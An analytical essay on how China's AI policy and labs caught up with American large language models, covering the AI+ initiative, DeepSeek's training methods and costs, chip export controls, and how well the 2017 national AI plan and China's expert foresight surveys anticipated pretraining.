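Premier Li Qiang launched the "AI+" initiative in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, though Carnegie dates the announcement to a party conference on the economy in December 2024. It aimed to spread AI through the whole economy, as the earlier "Internet+" policy had done with the internet. Li did not mention large models in 2024, but a year later he promised to support their wide use. Carnegie calls AI+ at this stage "a policy meme, a rallying cry", because it didn't assign specific jobs to specific ministries. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to the translators' introduction to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

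Detailed national policy arrived in August 2025 with the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its section "Enhance the fundamental capabilities of models" calls for "more efficient model training and inference methods" (inference means running a trained model) and better ways to test what models can do. Another section calls for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". The State Council also set targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). It wanted a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90 per cent by 2030, but did not explain how to measure either.

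In March 2026, the government published its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that it was the first such plan since large models became popular and the United States restricted chip exports. In Euclera's translation, the government promises the "coordinated development of general-purpose large language models and industry-specific models". It also wants officials to use large language models in their work, in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner", and to study whether to build very large computing clusters.

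China's central government took almost 33 months after ChatGPT's release to produce a detailed national policy for large models. By then, DeepSeek-R1 had been out for seven months. The early steps that could have helped companies catch up were the softer rules of 2023 and local governments' offers of computing power.

### How quickly the gap narrowed

An institute under the science ministry counted at least 79 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters by late May 2023, 38 of them from Beijing, according to Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40 per cent, by July 2025.

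The regulator's list of approved services grew just as fast. Cui (2025) reports 64 services for December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert puts it at 796 two months later.

These figures mostly measure how many organisations took part and are poor evidence of quality, because a company can cheaply adapt a model that another developer has published and release it as new. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which counts only notable models, lists 50 from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global (2026).

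The difference in private investment is much larger. The same index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. The previous year's edition put 2024 investment at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures leave out much of China's spending, since big companies also spend their own profits and the state invests through funds. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. A national AI investment fund set up that January had about 60 billion yuan, roughly 25 times what the AI megaproject had offered in its four rounds from 2018 to 2022.

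Estimates of the performance gap are given in months or percentages. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index and measures how much earlier an American model reached the same score as a Chinese one. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also estimates the lag in months. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes DeepSeek's own estimate. The Stanford index and Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, compare scores directly, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports on both.

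| Period | Source | Chinese models compared with the best American ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, in China Daily | 2.7% behind |
| April 2026 | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek on V4, in CFR | 3 to 6 months behind |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 9% behind |
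| After September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 3% behind |

A gap of a few per cent and a gap of eight months can describe the same two models. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, which is 5 per cent lower. But OpenAI's o4-mini had already scored 144.9 in April, seven and a half months earlier. The lag depends on how fast the leaders are improving:

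$$\text{lag in months} \approx \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points the leaders gain per month}}$$

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, so it is the less useful number. If the leaders speed up, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. CFR thinks this may be happening, because American companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models.

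Progress has also been uneven across tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents in mid-2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, though, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from Beijing-based Moonshot, performed well below the best models on cyberattack tasks such as developing exploits (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

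Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. Both figures look exaggerated, since Epoch's estimates of the gap since 2023 range from four to 14 months. A fairer starting point is GPT-3, which a Chinese team took 27 months to match. Narrowing the gap from 27 months to about seven is still fast, and most of that improvement seems to have come early. Since then, Chinese companies have mainly kept pace with the frontier, which has advanced a very long way.

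### DeepSeek

DeepSeek did more than any other company to restore official confidence, but it owed very little to the plan. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that he had co-founded and that uses machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips in 2021. Under the assumptions used earlier for the cost of a grant, that cluster could have trained GPT-3 in about three days.

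The science ministry finished naming its national team in 2019, four years before DeepSeek existed, and there is no sign that a state research programme paid for DeepSeek's main models. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before early 2025, when its success cut the value of American technology shares by a trillion dollars.

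DeepSeek released V3, the model underneath R1, in December 2024. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and the network picks eight of them for each token, along with one that always runs, so a token passes through only 37 billion parameters. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 37 \text{ billion} \times 14.8 \text{ trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

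This is about ten times GPT-3's compute but about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

The engineers also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. They compressed the keys and values that a transformer stores for every earlier token, which reduces the memory needed to process long texts. They used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for China with slower connections between chips, so they arranged the work so that the chips could exchange data while calculating.

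R1, from January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning. It writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek first tried to teach this to an experimental version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software checked them, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running a program against tests. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

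$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of $+1.7$ and each wrong one $-0.6$. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems the model can solve some of the time, which is why it works so much better with a strong pretrained model.

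R1-Zero's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples. Four months after OpenAI previewed o1, R1 roughly matched it in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek published the parameters and described the method, so other developers could build on both.

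The cost of under $6 million given in many reports comes from DeepSeek's own report on V3, and it covers only the model's final training: 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or $5.6 million. The company stated that it left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million. DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, again for computing alone. The low cost of the final run was an achievement, but $6 million would not have been enough to repeat the whole project.

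DeepSeek would have been a poor fit for a megaproject grant because it had no partner institutions, no customers to provide matching funds and no accuracy target it could sensibly promise three years ahead. It did have a single owner who could decide to spend a lot of money on an uncertain idea. The GLM team at Tsinghua had failed to find such a backer in 2021. A ministry could hardly have picked a hedge fund in 2017 as the future leader in language models, but China's government largely left DeepSeek alone and let it hire good graduates and buy chips.

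DeepSeek is still only one case, chosen because it succeeded. Other leading Chinese developers began differently. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and Qwen came from Alibaba. The state has also intervened more in DeepSeek since the release of R1. According to the Carnegie Endowment, provincial officials reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's managers and have told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports.

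### What the state could and could not provide

The government could help most quickly by issuing permits, which it controlled, and almost as quickly by creating demand. After DeepSeek released R1, state-owned companies and local governments hurried to install its models, for example to help search for missing people, and Liaoning province announced a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Carnegie attributes part of this rush to officials who wanted to look competent, and compares it with the rush to buy AI after the 2017 plan. This demand came after R1, so it does not help explain how R1 came about.

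Computing centres took longer to build but still went up fast. China's industry ministry counted 788 billion billion operations a second of AI computing capacity in June 2025. At 40 per cent efficiency, that would be enough to train GPT-3 in about 17 minutes, but nobody could do this in practice because the chips are spread across many sites and come from different makers. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy for telecommunications, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each. A local government can fill a hall with processors in a year or two, but they may be of little use to a team that needs thousands of identical, well-connected ones.

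The Chinese government could not supply the best chips. The American rules of October 2022 blocked chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay just within those limits. A year later the United States tightened the rules to block the H800 too. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the 16-bit speed of its top chip of that generation. The H20 has fast memory, however, so it is much better at running models than at training them. The United States stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. More money for Chinese chipmakers could not solve the problem quickly, because the most advanced factories rely on lithography machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company that is barred from selling them to China.

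Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest how much this mattered by 2025, though the figures for recent models are speculative.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
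| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ |

If these figures are right, Alibaba's largest model used less compute than GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier, yet scored far higher on Epoch's index. Better methods evidently made up for a lot of missing hardware. Stockpiles and the H800 had reduced the effect of the early controls, but the difference in compute was large by 2025, and that year Carnegie thought a chip shortage might delay DeepSeek's next big model. DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026, 15 months after R1, with smaller updates in between.

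Chinese developers also learn from American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which takes much less compute than learning the same abilities from raw data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation makes it easier to stay close behind a leader than to overtake one, and it works only while the leader's models remain accessible.

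Both kinds of access were under threat in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Moonshot is an interested party forecasting a worst case, but its forecast shows that at least one leading Chinese developer depends on chips outside China. No Chinese ministry can guarantee access to those chips.

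### How much the 2017 plan helped

Some analysts see the turn as the 2017 plan working as intended. Johnson traces the goal of general AI from the plan through a 2018 Politburo session and a state-backed general AI institute founded in Beijing in 2020 to the AI+ policy of 2025. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney also treats AI+ as a continuation of the 2017 plan. Heide disagrees that the goal goes back to the plan, since the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. He describes 2023 as a clear shift towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind.

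The 2017 plan's wording partly supports both views, because it mentions general AI but only briefly. In any case, a government can hold a goal for years without doing much to achieve it. The more important disagreement is whether the plan produced people, money and machines that companies could redirect to large models in 2023.

The case that the 2017 plan helped China build large models is strongest for its effect on the supply of researchers. China's education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019, so the first four-year class graduated in 2023, just as companies were rushing to hire. DeepSeek recruited mostly in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied the people behind five of its papers in 2025 and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Engineers from the face-recognition boom also had useful skills. But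 Tsinghua and Peking University had excellent computer science departments long before 2017, and AlphaGo and high salaries would have attracted students without any plan. Nobody has measured how many more researchers China had because of the plan.

The evidence about investment is weaker. China's share of worldwide investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, according to Carnegie. The State Council released the plan in late July 2017, so it can't have caused the whole increase, and much of the money in those years went to computer vision. Official enthusiasm also doesn't reliably attract private investors. In the first quarter of 2025, when AI+ was under way and R1 had just been released, venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half from a year earlier.

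State-backed laboratories had helped train several of the large models of 2021, and some of their staff later joined other teams. But DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on a private cluster, and the most useful chips were American. Without the 2017 plan, China would still have had Baidu, Alibaba, its best universities and High-Flyer, all of which had strong reasons to respond to ChatGPT. The plan probably made the response somewhat faster by adding to the supply of trained people, but it is hard to credit the plan with more.

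By 2023, China had a great capacity, whatever its source, to pursue goals that others had shown to be reachable. Tang Jie of the GLM project told China Daily in October 2026 that the country still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture. He also wanted China to produce more breakthroughs of its own instead of improvements to existing approaches.

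## Whether the 2017 ideas have returned

An idea was early only if people later made it work in roughly the form first proposed. If a different method later met the same need, the proposal was right about the need and wrong about how to meet it. A defender of the 2017 plan can say that its five directions have all arrived, citing multimodal models, teams of AI agents, assistants, robots and models that look up documents. To call the plan early, the defender would also have to show that these systems work in roughly the way it proposed.

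| 2017 direction | Closest present form | Main origin of the present form |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Language models that look up documents | Pretraining, combined with search |
| Crowd intelligence | Teams of AI agents | Pretraining |
| Cross-media intelligence | Multimodal models | Pretraining |
| Human-machine hybrid intelligence | AI assistants | Pretraining and human feedback |
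| Autonomous intelligent systems | Driverless cars and robots | Robotics, with pretraining taking over more of the work |

### Explicit knowledge

The usual way to give a language model outside knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts documents into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network does the same with the user's question. The software then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's input. A family asking about warfarin and aspirin would get an answer based on drug leaflets. A pharmacist could usually fix a wrong answer by correcting the leaflet, and being able to fix answers this way was one of the main attractions of a knowledge graph.

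Retrieval-augmented generation grew out of pretraining. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, introduced it under this name in 2020, using a pretrained language model and a search component built on BERT. They stored ordinary Wikipedia passages, so nobody had to extract entities and relations first.

Pan Yunhe and Zhuang Yueting, who in January 2017 had called for turning big data into structured knowledge, now treat such knowledge as an addition to large models. *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote with Wu Fei and others, reviews ways of supplying it, including retrieval, special training objectives and the use of knowledge graphs in a model's instructions. They want to fix outdated information, false statements and poor explanations. They also write that hand-designed logical reasoners often held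 too little knowledge for complex science problems, and that researchers turned to large neural networks because these could retain and use more. In 2017 the aim was to build a store of knowledge and reason from it, whereas now the store helps a model that can already answer most questions.

Formal logic has made a stronger comeback in mathematics. Models now write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. A Lean proof is explicit knowledge in the full 2017 sense because people can read it and a computer can verify it. At a Beijing conference in June 2026, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie proposed doing the same for software by stating exactly what a program must do, writing it, and having AI prove that it does so, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). This return of formal logic is the best evidence that the AI 2.0 scientists were right to want checkable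 results. But Lean came from Microsoft in 2013, and the models learned to write it through pretraining and further training, so the explicit knowledge is mostly the system's output rather than the source of its ability.

### Crowds made of machines

Teams of AI agents resemble crowd intelligence in how they divide work. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Smaller teams are more common. Wu and colleagues describe systems in which one agent solves a mathematics problem and another checks the answer. They also describe MetaGPT, a framework that gives its agents the standard procedures of a software team.

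Some of the research problems that Li Wei and colleagues listed in 2017 apply to these teams too, such as splitting up the task, combining the results and catching mistakes. Keeping the members motivated, which was a large part of running EyeWire, is no longer a problem. The main change is that copies of a pretrained model have replaced the volunteers, and developers can run as many as they can pay for.

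Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however. A majority of 25 independent people, each right 70 per cent of the time, reaches about 98 per cent. Suppose that 25 agents have the same individual accuracy, but that on half of the questions they all give the same answer. Their majority is then right

$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.98 = 0.84$$

of the time, which is about what five independent people would achieve. Checking a proof in Lean avoids this problem because the software doesn't share the agents' misconceptions. Most questions have no such checker, so the 2017 research on quality control may still be useful here.

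Crowd intelligence has survived in a smaller role. In its May 2023 measures on general AI, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) planned an online platform where professionals would be offered incentives to label data in detail. This resembles the crowd intelligence Li and colleagues described, except that the crowd prepares training material for large models.

### Images, video and sound

Cross-media intelligence is the direction that looks best today. The leading models accept text and images together, and many also handle sound or video. Pan was right that AI would have to combine them and that more of its data would come from mixed media.

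His own proposal for doing this was "visual knowledge", which he developed further in 2019. A system would store each visual concept as a set of typical examples and a permitted range of variation. For an apple, it might store red, green and yellow examples, along with limits on shape and colour beyond which the object is more likely to be a pear. It would also store relations, such as where the core sits inside the apple, and operations for turning or reshaping the object. A person could inspect all this, and the system could use it to generate images of apples it had never been shown.

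The difficulty is acquiring the knowledge, which also defeated Cyc. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (Wang, Yang and Pan, 2024) acknowledges both the "tremendous success" of large models and the serious challenge of acquiring visual knowledge, and suggests using large-scale statistical learning to build it. Its example of a visual foundation model is Meta's Segment Anything, which marks the outlines of objects and was trained on more than a billion outlines in over 11 million pictures. At first, people corrected outlines that the model proposed, much like the players of EyeWire. Once the model was good enough, it drew nearly all the training outlines itself.

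Multimodal models largely met the aim of cross-media intelligence without Pan's method. There is more continuity in institutions. In 2023 Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) founded a national key laboratory of "cross-media general artificial intelligence", according to a BIGAI brochure. But despite the laboratory's name, its researchers may use quite different methods from those proposed in 2017.

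### Assistants and their users

The 2017 forecast that people and machines would work together was correct, since hundreds of millions of people now work with an AI assistant. It was also fairly safe, because nearly every useful computer program before 2017 had a human user.

One idea from the hybrid-intelligence survey did become central. Zheng Nanning and colleagues wanted people's responses to improve the machine, and companies do train assistants on human rankings of their answers. But the technique came from Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, who published it in June 2017, a month before the plan. It also needs a capable pretrained model, since ranking answers is of little use if all of them are bad.

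The claim that machines will always need human partners is harder to defend. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in June 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's large-model team, said that the previous generation of models was mostly good at carrying out clear instructions, but the best models were now starting to plan experiments and design the measures of success. Luo thought their main remaining gap with top researchers was in asking valuable questions, and that it was shrinking, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). An Bo, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, disagreed in part, arguing that AI can't keep improving in a closed loop without feedback from real users. Even if An is right, supplying feedback to a machine that does most of the work would be a much smaller role for people than Zheng had in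 mind.

### Robots and driverless cars

Autonomous systems are the most likely to have developed separately from language models. Motors, sensors, batteries and control software improved through engineering that predates ChatGPT, and China's funding for driverless cars and drones after 2017 probably helped build its supply chain.

Pretraining is now taking over perception and planning, however. In a June 2024 text from his institute, Tsinghua AIR, Zhang Yaqin explained how this might work for cars. A generative model can create realistic recordings of rare dangers, which developers never have enough of. One large network, trained from sensor input to driving decision, can replace many small programs that each do one task. A large model in the cloud supplies common sense, while a smaller one in the car reacts quickly. Zhang predicted that 2025 would be the "ChatGPT moment" for driverless cars.

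Beijing's plans for robots divide the work in a similar way. The Beijing Municipal Government's *关于《北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明* calls for a large model as the robot's "brain" and a library of movement skills as its "cerebellum". It also lists problems that pretraining has not solved: robot data is hard to collect, datasets are small, and simulators are not physically realistic.

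The robots' form is also surprising, because Pan had thought machines modelled on living things were a poor bet for China. The star of the Beijing academy's 2025 conference was Wang Xingxing, whose company Unitree makes four-legged robots and humanoids. Robots boxed and danced on the main stage. In 2026 the conference's focus shifted to "world models", which learn to predict how a physical scene will change. Wang Zhongyuan, the academy's president, described this as a step from predicting the next token to predicting the next physical state. If he is right, the newest approach in robotics extends the central idea of pretraining to the physical world.

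### Continuity in official policy

Officials have kept much of the 2017 vocabulary. Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, told the same conference in June 2023 that the future lay in combining brains and computers and in collaboration between people and machines. According to CSIS's translation of the speech, Wu added intelligent machines as a fourth space to Pan's three (the physical world, human society and cyberspace). He also said that ChatGPT combined the methods of AI's three major schools, by which he presumably meant symbolic reasoning, neural networks, and learning by acting in an environment. ChatGPT is a neural network that learned partly from rewards, so the last two are easy to find in it, but symbolic reasoning, on which the 2017 agenda relied most, is much harder to find.

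By March 2024 Wu was a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He said China should explore several routes to general AI, including group intelligence, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous decision-making. These are close to three of the five directions. The resemblance is unsurprising because he had been president of Zhejiang University, where Pan, Zhuang and Wu Fei work.

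In its measures of May 2023, Beijing's city government put large models first but kept the alternatives open. Items 7 to 10 cover algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware for large models. Item 11 covers "new paths", meaning general-purpose agents, robots and brain-inspired computing.

National research funding has stayed closer to the 2017 methods. CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, a translation of a call for proposals, largely repeats the 2022 guide's account of deep learning's weaknesses and its proposal to combine rules with learning. Zhuang and colleagues had recommended that combination in 2017. The 2025 guide also requests methods that need little annotated data. Large models already meet part of that request because they are pretrained on unannotated text, and CSET notes that the programme also funds work on them.

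Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, makes the strongest argument for continuity. To show that the goal of general AI dates from 2017, he quotes the plan's call for mathematical models of general AI. But he later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for general AI, although the phrase he quotes contains it. He also interprets Xi Jinping's 2018 speech to the Politburo as presupposing this goal, even though Xi did not use the term. By that standard, almost any call for breakthroughs would be evidence of the goal.

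Johnson's case is better for later years. In April 2025, for example, Shanghai launched a programme on general AI that covered robots, science, space, groups and brain-inspired computing. He may well be right that the goal goes back to 2017. That doesn't support the claim that the plan was early, because a government can want general AI throughout and still back the wrong way of building it.

### Chinese doubts about large models

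Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET study, that China is wisely keeping other routes open while the West concentrates on one. They collected public statements by leading Chinese scientists, then looked for research that matched those statements. They searched CSET's database, in Chinese and English, for papers since 2021 that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found 35, and web searches added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses.

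This shows that such research exists at China's main AI institutions, but not that it is common or well funded, because the search terms selected papers on this subject and there is no matching count for the United States. Many of the 24 papers are also about improving large models, including a survey of how models learn from examples in their input, a method for adapting models efficiently, and another for adapting them to specialised fields. An American laboratory fully committed to large models could have published any of these.

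The scientists' doubts also differ in strength. Zhu Songchun, who founded BIGAI in 2020, rejects the approach, and only his position implies that building large models is the wrong way to start. He compares building large models in China to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon, and says they can't lead to general AI because they are uninterpretable, may leak data, have no cognitive architecture, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. Tang Jie, who built GLM, thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go" but may not be enough unless AI also has a physical body and borrows ideas from the brain. Huang Tiejun, the former head of the Beijing academy, also expects scaling to keep working, and wants to combine it with brain-inspired AI and robots that learn from live sensory input. Zhang Yaqin worries about large models' efficiency and their understanding of the physical world,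 and wants to connect them to knowledge graphs.

Zhu's claim about mathematics is now out of date. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's separate refutation came with a proof that software had checked. A system that can find such a result can reason mathematically in any ordinary sense of the term.

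In Zhu's partial defense, he objected to enlarging existing models, and size alone didn't produce the proofs. The successful models also learned to reason through trial and error, as DeepSeek-R1 did. But that training built on a pretrained model instead of replacing it with a new cognitive architecture. Hannas and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that step-by-step reasoning, as in OpenAI's o1, did not solve the lack of a "reasoning engine". In mathematics, that method has achieved much more than they expected.

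Several other doubts still stand:

- Nobody can reliably explain from a large model's parameters why it gave a particular answer.
- Models still state false things confidently. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that they do not know when they are wrong, and outside fields such as mathematics and programming there is often no automatic check.
- A model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use. An agent can keep notes, but it does not learn from a day's work as a new employee would.
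- They need far more text than a person does, and a great deal of computing power.
- Robots remain much less capable in an ordinary home than language models are at a desk. The people at the June 2026 conference who were most excited about world models still described them as being at an early stage.

The need for data and computing power is a weaker objection than it was in 2017, because it hasn't stopped progress. Language models' difficulty with the physical world is the most serious objection to the view that they can reach general AI on their own. But researchers are already trying to solve this by pretraining on video and robot data, and their success would not vindicate the 2017 methods.

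### Backing many routes

Funding alternatives to the leading method is sensible. Hannas and colleagues warn that a research "monoculture" leaves a country with nothing to fall back on if its approach stalls, and private companies have little reason to pay for ideas that may take 20 years. The cost can be modest. A 2025 draft policy for Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, would spend at most 300 million yuan a year on new model architectures, brain-inspired computing and other new paths, with up to 30 million per project. It sets the same annual ceiling for subsidies that help companies buy or rent computing power for large models. Because the first ceiling also covers new architectures for large models, real alternatives would probably get less than the full amount.

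Hannas and colleagues compare China's backing of brain-inspired general AI to its investment in solar panels, which gave it at least 75 per cent of world production. The comparison is poor because solar panels already worked when China decided to make them cheaply, whereas a government backing brain-inspired general AI does not yet know what the product is.

Calling the spread of funding foresight is harder to justify. Suppose that a ministry lists five routes, each with an independent one-in-five chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

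$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

so the ministry can expect to claim a success two times in three without knowing which route is best. The 2017 plan was itself a varied portfolio, with five directions and a long list of other theories and technologies. The science ministry still offered no task for training large language models on raw text until 2022. A long list of routes does not protect a country from missing the important one.

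A portfolio counts as a forecast only if its backers say in advance which route should win, at what, and by when. Zhu has partly done this. He told an interviewer that general AI must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values, and he proposed measuring it with a "Tong Test", modelled on the tests used for infants. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan Yuan, 2025) also reports that he prefers "small data, big tasks" to copying the American approach. In 2024 his institute presented Tongtong, a simulated little girl, as the first agent of this kind.

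Supporters of such an agent have not set a date by which it should beat one built on a large model, preferably on a test that someone else designed. Without a date, they can count almost any success for their side. For example, BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) reposts an article that calls DeepSeek's cheap chatbot good news for Zhu, although the chatbot runs on a large language model and Zhu questions the dominance of such models.

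## What the episode shows about state technology forecasting

China works hard at technology foresight, the organised attempt to predict which technologies will matter. Between 2003 and 2006, the science ministry surveyed 1,400 experts in two large rounds and used their answers to select key technologies, according to *National technology roadmapping of China* (2010). The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran its own survey in the same period, looking about 20 years ahead. In 2015, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation started a study of engineering up to 2035, which surveyed experts in 11 areas. They have since run a follow-up study looking ahead to 2040.

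Pan's five directions came from a separate study by the Academy of Engineering, and there is no sign that he took them from any of these surveys. The surveys are therefore probably not to blame for the 2017 agenda. But China's forecasters missed regular chances to notice what the agenda left out.

### How a Delphi survey produces agreement

The usual method is the Delphi survey. The RAND Corporation developed it in the United States, and Japan adopted it for national forecasts in the 1970s. Organisers list candidate technologies and ask experts to rate each one anonymously. They then show the same experts a summary of the answers and ask again. Yuan (2025), who works at a science policy academy under the science ministry, describes the Chinese procedure in *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* as two rounds followed by a "consensus test".

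Anonymity is a real advantage, because it stops a famous academician from winning an argument by rank. Experts who disagree with the majority can also explain why, and may persuade the others. But answers can converge without any new reasons, simply because people move towards what everyone else said. Suppose that in 2017 a hundred experts had rated the importance of training language models on raw text, from 0 to 10. Ninety of them give it 2, and ten specialists give it 9. The median $m$ is 2. In the second round, each expert moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards it:

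$$x_i' = x_i + \lambda\,(m - x_i)$$

If $\lambda$ is one half, the specialists drop to 5.5 and everyone else stays at 2. The gap between the two groups halves, and the average falls from 2.7 to 2.35, though nobody has learned anything about language models. The organisers now see mild, fairly settled indifference. The first round was more informative because it showed that one expert in ten thought this was among the most important technologies on the list.

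These numbers are invented, and some correction is healthy because specialists often overrate their own subject. But a consensus test screens out disagreement, which may be the best clue that a technology is worth a small investment.

The questions experts answer about each technology also matter. Yuan lists some, including how far China is behind the leading countries and how many years industry will need to put the technology to use. Large language models did not exist in 2017, so no country led in them and an expert could not have estimated China's gap. Yuan also wants key technologies to be usable within five to ten years and to meet good market demand. Pretraining would have met the time limit, but nobody could have shown that there was demand for it.

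### What the academy's yearly lists contained

The Chinese Academy of Engineering has also published a yearly list of "engineering fronts" since 2017, so readers can check what its experts noticed and when. *Engineering Fronts 2020* (2020) explains the method. For information and electronic engineering, analysts began with 199,347 highly cited papers from 2014 to 2019. Software grouped papers that were often cited together into topics, which the analysts narrowed to 64 candidates. The academy knew that citations lag behind research, so it asked experts to fill the gaps with nominations. It then used surveys and meetings to choose the final ten.

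The editions from 2017 to 2021 contain fifty research headings in this field, none of them about pretrained language models. The table gives the nearest heading in each year.

| Edition | Nearest heading | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural networks and fuzzy logic | Combining networks with approximate rules |
| 2018 | Interpretable deep learning | Explaining what networks do, partly with symbolic reasoning |
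| 2019 | New-generation neural networks | New designs of many kinds, including attention models |
| 2020 | Adversarial learning | Finding and fixing inputs that fool a network |
| 2021 | Multimodal automatic machine learning | Automating the design of networks for text, images and sound |

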